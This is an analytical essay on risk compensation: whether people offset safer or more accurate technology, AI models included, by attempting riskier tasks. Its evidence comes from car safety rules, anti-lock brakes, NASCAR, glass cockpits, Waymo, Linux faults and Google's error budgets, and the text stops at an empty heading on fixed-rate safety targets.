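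To measure complacency toward language models directly, researchers could plant known errors in the same model's work at rates of 10%, 2% and 0.5%, then compare the share of errors reviewers catch at each rate. They would need to run the experiment for weeks, because Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring gets worse with experience.

### Ways to keep people checking

Planting errors in real work might also help. Many countries require airports to insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately afterward that the weapon was fake, and those whose detection rate falls too low have to take more training.

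Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with planted targets, and giving feedback after each, significantly improved detection of the real targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback.

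When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Planted AI errors would therefore have to resemble the ones a model currently makes, and each new model may make different ones. If a company planted invented citations like those AI produced in 2024, its lawyers could learn to catch a mistake its current model rarely makes but still overlook a real case quoted out of context.

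Planting errors also takes a lot of work. If a model makes errors in 2% of its answers, a company would have to add about nine faulty answers to every 100 real ones for reviewers to see errors in 10% of answers. It would also have to keep the planted errors from reaching customers.

Evidence from other searches is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the rare-target effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Becker and colleagues note that evidence conflicts on whether adding a second reader reduces the rare-target effect, and that doing so may cost too much.

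Training that consists only of warnings or practice seems unlikely to be enough. The radiologists who missed rare cancers were experts, and people in Bailey and Scerbo's experiments got worse at monitoring as they gained experience. Practice with realistic failures is more promising because it changes how common those failures seem, but Becker's results suggest that it would help only with failures like the ones people had practised on.

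Varying a machine's reliability kept people alert in the 1993 cockpit experiment, and Dell'Acqua suggests that some teams may do best with a less accurate AI. Either approach adds errors in the hope that people will catch them. Suppose a company split its work equally between the two models from the first example, which have error rates of 10% and 2%. The average error rate would be 6%, and reviewers would have to catch about 77% of errors to match the 1.4% error rate after review with the better model and a complacent user. Using only the old model would leave an error rate of 2.0% after review, even if the user caught 80% of errors again.

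Automated checks avoid this tradeoff because a software test runs the same way however rarely it finds an error. If tests removed half of the better model's errors before a person saw them, and that person still missed 70% of the rest, escaped errors would fall from 1.4% to 0.7%. The person might check even less because of the tests, but even with no human checking the rate would be 1.0%. Tests help less with errors that are hard to define in advance, and an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the model whose work it is checking.

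A large medical trial shows that a well-designed system can reduce human checking without letting more errors through. Heydari describes MASAI, a mammography trial in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them detect cancer. Compared with two radiologists working without AI, the system reduced the number of readings by 44.3% while finding a similar number of cancers. A follow-up found higher sensitivity and no increase in false alarms. The AI in MASAI was built for a single task and tested against known outcomes, whereas people might use a general assistant for tasks as different as drafting a lease and debugging a website.

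How a product presents its work also affects what people notice. Heydari cites research from 2021 in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations without helping them tell good ones from bad. Interfaces that forced people to think before accepting reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but took more effort to use. A company could use such interfaces only for the few actions where an error would be serious, such as deleting customer records, and let agents rename files without asking.

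## What happened with cars, aircraft and other machines

People have used today's AI models for only a few years, but they have driven cars and flown aircraft for over a century. Engineers have made both much safer in that time, and police, insurers and accident investigators have recorded the failures. We can use those records to test, over a longer period, whether people offset improvements by attempting more.

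The comparison is imperfect because a better AI model makes fewer mistakes, whereas much safety equipment, such as seat belts, only makes mistakes less harmful. Better brakes and cockpit instruments are closer to a better model because they are meant to prevent accidents.

### Seat belts and the Peltzman effect

In the mid- to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He had asked an assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant couldn't find any benefit, Peltzman recalled in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016).

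Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, according to Econlib. The increase fully offset the decrease, so total road deaths did not change. Economists now call this kind of response the *Peltzman effect*, even when it cancels only part of the improvement.

Other researchers soon disputed the size of the effect. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited studies in which belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupants' deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

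They could disagree so widely because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the rules. If a statistical model predicts 50,000 deaths without the rules and 50,000 people die, the rules look useless. If a slightly different model predicts 55,000, the same rules seem to have saved 5,000 lives. Researchers can't rerun the traffic of 1966 the way they can run old requests through a new AI model.

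Laws requiring seat belt use allow a sharper before-and-after comparison. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety research centre, reviewed several studies of these laws. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain's law took effect in January 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about attributing the increases to belted drivers, since other things may have changed too.

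In the United States, the economists William Evans and John Graham found that seat belt laws reduced harm to car occupants by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted, so the offset for occupants was close to zero. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

Testing the same people before and after a change makes it easier to identify the cause. In Streff and Geller's go-kart experiment, participants who began without a belt and then put one on sped up significantly. Janssen found that people who didn't normally wear belts drove faster on a Dutch motorway when they had to wear one. These results show that people respond to protection, but they don't show that faster driving cancels all of its benefit.

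*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag and 270 who switched to one with anti-lock brakes. More cautious drivers were more likely to get these features, so comparing cars with and without them would have exaggerated their benefits. After allowing for this, Winston and colleagues found that the features had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

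That is weak evidence of a full offset for injuries. Of the 646 accidents in the original sample, only 16 caused an evident injury or worse. Engineers had estimated that airbags would reduce the chance of injury by 20%, which would change a total of 16 by about three. Winston and colleagues also had no data on the drivers' speed.

Most earlier tests had found some offsetting behaviour, according to the same paper. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid's list can't show how large the offset typically is, because that part of its review gathers studies that support the hypothesis. Leonard Evans's broader review found it uncommon for offsetting behaviour to cancel a safety benefit completely. For cars, a partial offset that varies by device fits the evidence better than any single percentage.

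### Taxis with better brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can steer while braking hard. The brakes had performed well in tests, and forecasters expected them to reduce severe crashes in Germany by 10–15% if every car had them. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl ran an unusually good test of this by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without the new brakes.

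The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more near misses. In a further year of records, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

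At face value, the offset was about 100%. A single taxi fleet may be too small to reveal a 10% improvement, but the changes in driving make a large offset believable. The trial found that drivers both drove more aggressively and paid less attention because they felt safer. The reduced attention resembles automation complacency more than a move to harder tasks.

Other drivers behaved similarly. For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the airport route in Oslo. According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes crash studies in which an increase in single-vehicle crashes "almost completely" cancelled the advantage of anti-lock brakes.

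Faster driving is only one possible explanation for those crashes. Drivers who aren't used to the brakes may apply them wrongly, or swerve off the road because they can now steer during an emergency stop. Practice or training would reduce crashes of this kind, but might not reduce those caused by drivers choosing to go faster.

Drivers who give up some safety to go faster get a shorter trip in return. In the Econlib article, the economist David Henderson recalls driving at 65 to 70 miles per hour when his daughter asked to undo her belt and reach for a book. He slowed to 55 while she did. Henderson argues that going faster with belts on benefited the family, a benefit that a count of deaths and injuries leaves out. Similarly, a user who delegates a harder task and fails as often as before still gains something that the failure rate doesn't measure.

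### More crashes, fewer injuries

Stock-car racing allows a cleaner test because officials record every race and require the same safety equipment for all drivers. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the main American series. Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but total injuries still fell, according to Microeconomics and Behaviour's *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010).

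Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, examined the period when NASCAR made drivers wear a head and neck restraint. Serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased, along with the danger to spectators and pit crews.

Andrew Maness studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and estimated that a 10% improvement in driver safety made drivers up to 3.8% more reckless, according to Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014). If injuries rise in proportion to recklessness, a 3.8% increase in recklessness would mean that the improvement reduced injuries by 6.6% instead of 10%, an offset of 34%. Maness also estimated that the restraint, softer track walls and a redesigned car together increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%. If that equipment halved the chance of serious injury in a wreck, the extra wrecks would cancel less than 4% of the benefit.

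NASCAR's accident rate thus rose while harm to drivers fell. Building Speed's *Is Stockcar Racing the Safest Form of Motorsports?* (2020) reports that deaths in the national series stayed fairly constant from decade to decade until the 2000s, and that the last on-track death was in 2001. Someone who judged the equipment by the number of crashes would have concluded that it made racing more dangerous.

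Formula One did worse. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged, an offset of 100%. One possible reason is that fear held drivers back more when racing was so deadly. NASCAR driver Jeff Burton told ABC News, in *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR*, that safer cars let drivers concentrate on speed. Drivers who already do so have little caution left to lose if cars become safer still.

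Skydiving's record resembles NASCAR's more than Formula One's. Its fatality rate fell, contrary to Booth's rule, but the causes of death changed. Some skydivers now fly small, fast parachutes and deliberately land at high speed, which can kill them even when the parachute works perfectly. This shift to riskier landings did not fully offset the gains in safety.

### Electronic displays in light aircraft

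The closest parallel to users bringing harder tasks to AI comes from private flying. In the early 2000s, makers of light aircraft replaced cockpit dials with computer screens, or "glass cockpits", that can also show maps, weather and terrain. The US National Transportation Safety Board compared aircraft with each kind of cockpit, all built between 2002 and 2006, and expected the new displays to make flying safer. The figures below come from two accounts of its study, AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) and Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*.

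| | Conventional cockpit | Glass cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2,848 | 5,516 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 141 | 125 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 23 | 39 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | About 3.7 | About 3.7 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| Average trip | 25 miles | 96 miles |

Pilots with glass cockpits had about as many accidents per hour as pilots of conventional aircraft, but more than twice as many fatal ones. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) explains that they made longer trips and spent more time flying on instruments, while conventional aircraft were used more for teaching. Student pilots have many accidents during takeoff and landing, but at speeds that people usually survive. The data on trip length came from flights that ended in accidents, so they may not describe ordinary flights.

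If the displays encouraged pilots to attempt longer trips in worse weather, that would be task migration with an offset above 100% for fatal accidents. An earlier study by the pilots' association AOPA supports this explanation. FlightGlobal reports that aircraft with the new technology did up to three times worse in weather-related accidents, partly because relatively new pilots were flying them in a wider range of conditions. A reader of Trescott's article likewise argued that a glass cockpit "invites" a pilot to attempt a business trip they might otherwise have cancelled.

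But people who already planned long trips may have bought aircraft with glass cockpits. When a member of the safety board asked whether the aircraft or the mission explained the difference, a staff member couldn't say for sure. The estimates of hours flown were also uncertain, because only 24.7% of owners of conventional aircraft and 33% of owners of glass-cockpit aircraft answered the survey, according to Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?*.

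Splitting the flights by type doesn't remove the gap. The two groups had equally low fatal accident rates on teaching flights, but glass aircraft had a higher rate on personal and business trips. Their rate was also higher by day and by night, and in good and poor visibility. Their pilots had more experience, which should have lowered the rate.

*The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, a later AOPA report by Kenny, offers another explanation: glass cockpits were most common in a more dangerous class of aircraft. Kenny counted accidents from 2001 to 2010 in three groups. The rates below, calculated from his counts, are fatal accidents per 1,000 years of aircraft service.

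| Aircraft | Share of conventional service | Share of glass service | Conventional rate | Glass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-powered models, often used for training | 39% | 14% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| More powerful older designs | 57% | 34% | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| New designs from Cirrus and Columbia | 4% | 51% | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| All three groups | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.27 |

Glass-cockpit aircraft had a lower fatal accident rate than conventional aircraft in every group, but a higher rate overall. If they had been distributed across the groups in the same proportions as conventional aircraft, their overall rate would have been about 0.72. In the terms used for AI, the change in mix produced an offset of roughly 140%.

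That figure depends on small numbers, such as four fatal accidents in low-powered glass aircraft, and Kenny doubts that the differences within groups are significant. The displays may also have had little to do with the shift. Cirrus and Columbia introduced their new designs at about the same time and soon sold nearly all of them with glass cockpits, so a buyer who wanted the aircraft got the displays too.

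The new designs' accidents also weren't mostly the result of harder flights. More than half of the fatal accidents in their glass versions happened in daylight and good visibility, and an unusually large share involved stalls, in which the wings lose lift. But pilots in each group may have used the displays to fly in worse weather. Kenny had no data on flying time in different conditions, so he couldn't tell whether more flying in worse conditions had hidden a larger safety benefit. AOPA later removed the report from its website, according to an editor's note in *Report compares glass, analog panel safety*.

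Greenspun (2018) notes in *General aviation accident rate flat for a decade despite fancier technology* that neither the total nor the fatal accident rate in private flying as a whole changed much between 2006 and 2015, even though owners added better displays and weather data. The fatal accident rate later fell from 0.83 per 100,000 hours in 2017 to an estimated 0.68 in 2024, according to the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025). The flat decade therefore doesn't establish that the safety benefit of better equipment is permanently offset.

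Airlines had much better results. Their accident rates fell over many decades, even as they flew longer routes into busier airports. The NTSB has put the accident rate in private flying at 40 times that of large transport aircraft. Airline pilots need a separate qualification for each complex type of aircraft, and their companies and regulators limit the conditions in which they may fly. When glass cockpits arrived, private pilots usually had to arrange their own training, and they could decide alone whether to set off into bad weather.

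### Waymo's move onto harder roads

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has even more control over how its cars are used. Passengers choose a destination, but Waymo decides which roads its cars may use, when to open in a new city and when its software is ready. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads.

| Waymo's record | Driverless miles | Injury crashes compared with human drivers |
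|---|---|---|
| Reported in December 2023 | 7.1 million | 85% fewer |
| To December 2025 | 170.7 million | 82% fewer |
| To March 2026 | Over 220 million | 82% fewer |

The first row comes from The Verge Today, the second from Waymo and Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026), and the third from EVwire. Meanwhile, eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo has also expanded into airports and new cities, which it describes as increasingly complex.

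Since the totals are cumulative, a recent decline in safety could be hard to see. But about 50 million of the miles were driven in the first three months of 2026. If the human comparison stayed the same, injury crashes over those miles must have been about 78–86% rarer than for human drivers to keep the overall reduction at 82%. The figures show no sign of a collapse in safety as the service expanded.

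The steady percentage doesn't support Claim 2, even though Waymo's software presumably improved while its lead over human drivers barely changed, because the lead isn't an error rate. If a harder road doubles the crash rate for both human drivers and Waymo, Waymo's lead stays the same while twice as many of its trips end in a crash. These figures also don't measure how much the software improved on the original roads, so they can't provide an offset. Waymo could estimate one by tracking crashes per mile on the streets it has served since 2023 and comparing them with crashes per mile across its whole service.

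An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, close to Waymo's own figure, but the reduction in crashes seems to vary by city. For crashes of all kinds, Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. San Francisco's crowded streets may be harder for the software, but the gap could also come from differences in which crashes people report to the police. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't measure how the cars perform on freeways.

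Waymo's growth also differs from much AI use because its rides often replace trips with a human driver. More rides mean more crashes involving Waymo cars, but fewer crashes overall if people would otherwise have driven. When an agent builds software that nobody would otherwise have written, its errors don't replace human errors.

### What made the offset large or small

| Improvement | Who chose how to use it | Approximate offset |
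|---|---|---|
| Car safety rules of the 1960s | Drivers | Disputed, from almost none to 100% |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | Drivers | About 100% for accidents |
| Safety equipment in NASCAR | Racing drivers | Partial for injuries |
| Glass cockpits in light aircraft | Pilots and buyers | Above 100% for fatal accidents, from a change in the mix of aircraft |
| Waymo's software | The company | Unknown |

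The largest offsets occurred where the person at the controls could respond immediately and without anyone's permission. A taxi driver with better brakes can simply drive faster, while an airline captain who wants to fly a new route has to persuade the airline, which has to satisfy a regulator. Central control doesn't guarantee caution, though, because a company under pressure from rivals could send a whole fleet onto harder roads with one decision.

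People also have less reason to avoid risk when someone else bears part of the loss. In the seat-belt and NASCAR studies, the protected drivers were usually better off, while pedestrians, cyclists, spectators and pit crews faced more danger. Counting only the protected person's losses would understate the offset.

How much people change their behaviour also depends on how well they know about an improvement. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid describes an experiment in which Grant and Smiley tested this with 81 Canadian drivers. Those who had seen how much control anti-lock brakes gave them took curves faster and accelerated harder than those who hadn't. People can also respond to an improvement they don't feel directly. The Formula One study found that drivers responded most strongly to changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. They can't feel that chance, but they know what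 their equipment is for. Announcements that a new AI model makes fewer mistakes could therefore change what users attempt before they notice any difference.

Finally, rules can stop people from offsetting an improvement by taking more risks, but only if the rules cover those risks. Regulators made carmakers fit seat belts without controlling how aggressively people drove, and NASCAR required head restraints without forbidding risky passes. Waymo limits which roads its cars can use, so a passenger who trusts the car more can't send it somewhere harder. A company that limits its AI agent to refunds below $50 is doing something similar, but one that installs a more accurate model and lets employees decide what to delegate is closer to the Munich taxi fleet.

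## What happened with deployed software

Programmers have far better tools than they had in the 1980s. They could have used them to write the same programs with fewer bugs, or to write larger programs that fail about as often as the old ones. Records of computer failures show that they did some of both. Some companies also decide in advance how often a service may fail and then keep its failure rate near that level, a practice with no real equivalent for cars and light aircraft.

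### Tandem's outages

Tandem sold computers designed to keep running when a part failed. *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (Gray, 1990) counted the outages that Tandem's customers reported. By the end of the period, software caused 62% of them and system operations, the work of running the machines, caused 15%. Hardware faults and hardware maintenance were no longer a major cause. Customers under-reported outages caused by operations and the environment, but Gray reached the same conclusion about hardware after allowing for this.

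By contrast, a few years earlier, Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) had found that administration and software were the main causes of failure. Connect2NonStop's *NonStop Trends and Wins* (2025) reports that the study attributed the largest share of failures to administration, 25% to software, 18% to hardware and 14% to the environment.

Software's share of outages grew, but software failures per Tandem system seem to have hardly changed. The average system went about eight years between reported outages in 1985 and about 21 years in 1989. If software caused 25% of outages at the start and 62% at the end, it stopped a given system about once every 32 years in 1985 and once every 34 years in 1989. Nearly all the improvement therefore seems to have come from fewer outages with other causes, though the comparison is rough because the two shares come from separate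 studies.

The census doesn't show why. Programmers may have made as many mistakes as before in programs of the same size, or fewer mistakes per line in much larger programs. Customers would see the same number of software outages either way.

How often a customer had an outage also depended on how many systems it owned. A bank with two systems in 1985 could expect an outage about every four years. With five systems in 1989, it could still expect outages about as often, although each system had become more than twice as reliable.

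### More code in Linux, about as many faults

Researchers have measured both the size and the faults of Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most web servers. They ran automated checkers over successive versions to find particular kinds of mistake, such as using an invalid pointer or failing to release a lock. One group covered versions up to 2001, and another built similar checkers for versions from late 2003 to 2011.

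| | Linux 1.0 to 2.4.1 | Linux 2.6.0 to 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Code size | Over 17 times as large | 2.6 times as large |
| Faults found | Over 33 times as many | 12.5% more |
| Faults per line | Roughly doubled | Fell 57% |

In the first period, the kernel grew and its code became more faulty. In the second period, it kept growing, but each line became much less likely to contain these faults. The total number of faults stayed within a fairly narrow range during the second period, falling 18% by one version in the middle and then rising again.

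Faults per line fell by 57%, so the total would have fallen by the same percentage if the kernel had stayed the same size. The total rose by 12.5% instead, which means the growth in code offset about 122% of the improvement in the total, but none of the improvement in the rate per line. Depending on the measure they use, people could cite these versions of Linux to support the expectation that errors stay level or that they fall.

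The total number of faults can stay steady without anyone aiming for that. The checkers found 751 faults in version 2.6.0 and about 2,400 new ones over the next seven and a half years, or roughly 315 a year. Faults survived for about two and a half years on average. At those rates, about 790 faults would be present at any time, which is close to what the researchers found. Developers introduced new faults at a growing rate, but in many versions they removed even more.

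Many of the new faults came with new features. The Btrfs file system, for example, arrived in version 2.6.29 with 36 faults, which developers had reduced to six by version 3.0. The kernel's total could therefore stay level while its older parts became more reliable. CIFS, an earlier file system, went from 52 faults to two.

Device drivers, the code that controls hardware such as printers and network cards, also improved. In 2001 they had a far higher rate of some faults than the rest of the kernel, which drew researchers' attention to them. Within a few years their fault rate fell to the kernel's average, and it stayed there even though drivers remained the largest part of the code.

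Neither the total number of faults nor the rate per line measures how faults affect users. The default configuration of version 2.4.1 for an ordinary PC used only about 8% of the kernel's code, because most of the rest supported other hardware. A fault in a driver for a device that someone doesn't own can't crash their computer. The checkers also looked for faults in the code and didn't count crashes, and one fault in a function that runs often can do more harm than ten in functions that almost never run.

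### Spending an error budget

Unlike Tandem's customers and Linux's developers, Google's teams agree in advance on an acceptable failure rate for their online services. Site reliability engineers, who keep the services running, are under pressure to prevent outages, while product developers are under pressure to release new features quickly. These aims conflict because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, according to *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018).

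Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how the two groups settle the conflict with an *error budget*. The product's managers set a reliability target for the quarter, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The remaining 0.1% is the budget. A monitoring system counts the actual failures and subtracts them from the budget. Developers can release new versions until it runs out. Releases then stop while engineers make the service more reliable.

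Suppose a service has a monthly target of being available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Each new release causes an average of four minutes of downtime, and network faults and other problems cause 11 minutes a month. The developers can make eight releases a month before they reach the limit. If better testing halves the average downtime per release, they can use the improvement in several ways.

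| Situation | Releases | Downtime per release | Other downtime | Total downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Better testing, same releases | 8 | 2 minutes | 11 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Better testing, twice as many releases | 16 | 2 minutes | 11 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Better testing, riskier releases | 8 | 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 43 minutes |

The second row shows what users would get if the developers changed nothing else. Google prefers the last two rows. It treats a reliability target as "both a minimum and a maximum", because a service that greatly exceeds its target has missed chances to add features or cut costs. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which describes Google's methods, explains that a team would ideally use its whole error budget to launch things faster. Total downtime then stays near 43 minutes by design, no matter how good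 the testing becomes.

Only the last row resembles users bringing harder tasks to a better AI model. With 16 ordinary releases, each release causes half as much downtime as before, and total downtime stays the same only because there are more releases. With eight riskier releases that, for example, rewrite the payment system instead of moving a button, downtime per release also stays the same.

Google's reasons for not aiming higher resemble the sensible user's calculations. It estimates that one further step in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the previous one. In its example, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth only $900 to a service with $1 million in revenue. Users may not notice the improvement, since someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether the service behind it works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. Better developer tools don't weaken these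 reasons, except that they could make a further step cheap enough to be worthwhile.

The reliability target varies, though. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave YouTube a lower target than its business products because YouTube needed to change quickly. A team struggling to launch features can also loosen its target. O'Reilly lists pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to the rule that 100% reliability is the wrong goal. The Munich taxi drivers had accidents because of how they drove with anti-lock brakes, not because the brakes stopped working.

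A target stated as a percentage also allows more failures as a service grows. In Thurgood's example, a service with a 99.9% target and a million requests in four weeks can fail on 1,000 of them and still meet the target. At ten million requests, it can fail on 10,000. Failures of different severity count the same unless someone separates them. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both faults could affect the same number of requests, but Google would consider shutting down the whole service over the second.

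These documents describe a policy but don't report how close Google's services come to their targets. Thurgood's version makes exceptions for urgent repairs and security fixes during a freeze, and lets a team keep working on features if a company-wide network problem used up the budget. The budget works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. Without that authority, failures could gradually exceed what the target allows.

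### The lock service Google took down on purpose

An error budget limits what a service's own developers do with spare reliability. Other people can also use up that spare reliability by depending on the service more heavily. This happened with Chubby, an internal Google service that lets programs running on thousands of machines agree on which of them is in charge. Programs also came to use Chubby to look up one another's addresses.

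Chubby was reliable from early on. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* reports 61 outages in a sample equivalent to running one installation for 700 days. Of these, 52 lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to affect most programs much. The other nine amount to about one every 78 days for each installation. Developers rarely thought about the chance of failure and tended to treat Chubby as always available. In one system, hundreds of machines began recovery procedures lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new main server, though the switch usually took seconds. This multiplied both the duration of a single failure and the number of machines affected by about 100.

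Chubby's engineers first tried to discourage this by reviewing other teams' plans, supplying software that protected programs from short outages, and using the review after each outage to make other systems less sensitive to future outages. These measures weren't enough for the global version of Chubby, which ran in widely separated data centres and almost never failed. Teams kept building services that couldn't work without it, so its rare outages caused failures that Google's users could see.

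Google then began deliberately taking global Chubby down in any quarter when no real failure had pushed its availability below the target. Any team that had come to depend on Chubby without a backup found out soon after making the mistake. Google's *Service Level Objectives* draws the general lesson that users rely on the performance they get, whatever the published target, and advises teams not to "overachieve".

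The teams that depended on Chubby may have suffered more harm even as it failed less often. Suppose Chubby fails four times a year and each failure stops ten services, causing 40 service failures a year. If it improves to one failure a year but 60 services now can't run without it, the total rises to 60. Planned outages don't make Chubby more reliable, but they could reduce the number of services that can't run without it from 60 to a handful. They work much like the fake weapons in airport X-rays, by making a rare event common enough for people to prepare for it.

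This is the clearest case in the software record of reliability encouraging people to take on more risk. However, Chubby's users had stopped planning for its failure while still using it for the same purposes. That is closer to automation complacency, and they weren't necessarily attempting harder tasks. Google was also unusually well placed to shut the service down deliberately, since it controlled both Chubby and most of the services that depended on it. An AI company that switched off its model for an hour to test its customers' backups could disrupt hospitals and banks.

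### Release failures and AI tools

Outside Google's own services, the longest-running data on software releases come from DORA, a research programme now based at Google that surveys people who work in software. It asks them what share of their changes cause a failure that needs immediate repair (the *change failure rate*). The best-performing group reported a rate of about 5% in both 2023 and 2024. The worst-performing group reported 64% in 2023 and 40% in 2024.

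DORA forms its groups afresh each year from that year's answers, so a team can move between groups, and different teams respond each year. These figures therefore don't show that something keeps the best teams at 5%, or that the worst teams improved. The 2024 groups do show teams making different trade-offs. The second-ranked group released changes more often than the third, but had a change failure rate of 20%, compared with 10%.

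The change failure rate also depends on the size of each release. Suppose a programmer writes ten small changes, each with a 2% chance of causing a failure. The expected rate is 2% if the programmer releases them separately, but about 18% if the same code goes out as one release. A tool that leads people to release larger changes could therefore raise the rate even if it makes fewer mistakes per line.

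In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% decrease in the stability of releases and a 1.5% decrease in how much software teams delivered. DORA suggested that this might be because AI lets people write more code in the same time, so their changes may be getting larger. In the 2025 survey, greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery, but still with less stability.

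The change between the two years is consistent with teams using better AI tools to move faster rather than to fail less. If the tools reduce mistakes in a given piece of work, the lower stability would imply an offset above 100%. But we can't tell from the survey whether they do, because nobody repeated the same work with and without AI. The answers are also respondents' own estimates, and teams that were already rushing may have adopted AI sooner. Acceptance rates for AI-written changes on GitHub don't settle the question either.

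### Memory flaws in Android

Some kinds of defect become rare and stay rare even as developers attempt more. Programs written in C and C++ can read or overwrite memory they shouldn't, and attackers often exploit these *memory-safety* flaws. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them because their compilers reject code that might contain one.

Google's Android team began writing much of its new code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of its old code. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities found in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to below 20% in 2025. Memory-safety flaws are concentrated in new code because developers find and fix them over time, much as Linux developers removed most faults within a few years. Once new code added fewer flaws, the total shrank.

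Android kept gaining features during those years, so its developers did not achieve this by holding back. A programmer who trusts Rust may attempt a more complicated feature than they would have risked in C++, but the compiler applies the same rules to it. The extra ambition can still produce other mistakes, such as sending a photo to the wrong person, which breaks no rule about memory. Programmers can also switch off some of Rust's checks in marked sections, so the protection isn't complete.

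Tandem's hardware is a similar case. Engineers nearly eliminated hardware failures as a cause of outages, and they did not become a major cause again when customers ran more demanding software. In both cases the protection was part of the product and worked the same way however people used it. A team with a deadline, by contrast, can respond to a better testing tool by testing less.

The software record therefore supports a constant failure rate mainly where people manage software to a target rate, as Google's error budgets are meant to do. Elsewhere, whether the rate stays constant depends on the unit of measurement and the kind of fault. Linux's faults per line fell by more than half without such a target. If a company ran its AI agents on an error budget, 2% of their tasks might fail every quarter through several new models. The company could end that pattern by changing its target to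 1%, so the steady rate would be weaker evidence for Claim 2 than it appeared.

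## What this means for fixed-rate safety targets

A *fixed-rate safety target* is a ceiling on failures per task, hour or other unit that stays the same whatever people use the system for. Google's error budgets use such a ceiling, and a regulator or customer could similarly require an AI agent to make no more than one harmful mistake in 1,000 tasks. If users bring more consequential tasks as models improve, an agent can keep meeting the target while doing more damage. Engineers in older fields have reduced this problem by specifying how a system will be used as well as its allowed failure rate.

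### Targets that fix the use as well as the rate

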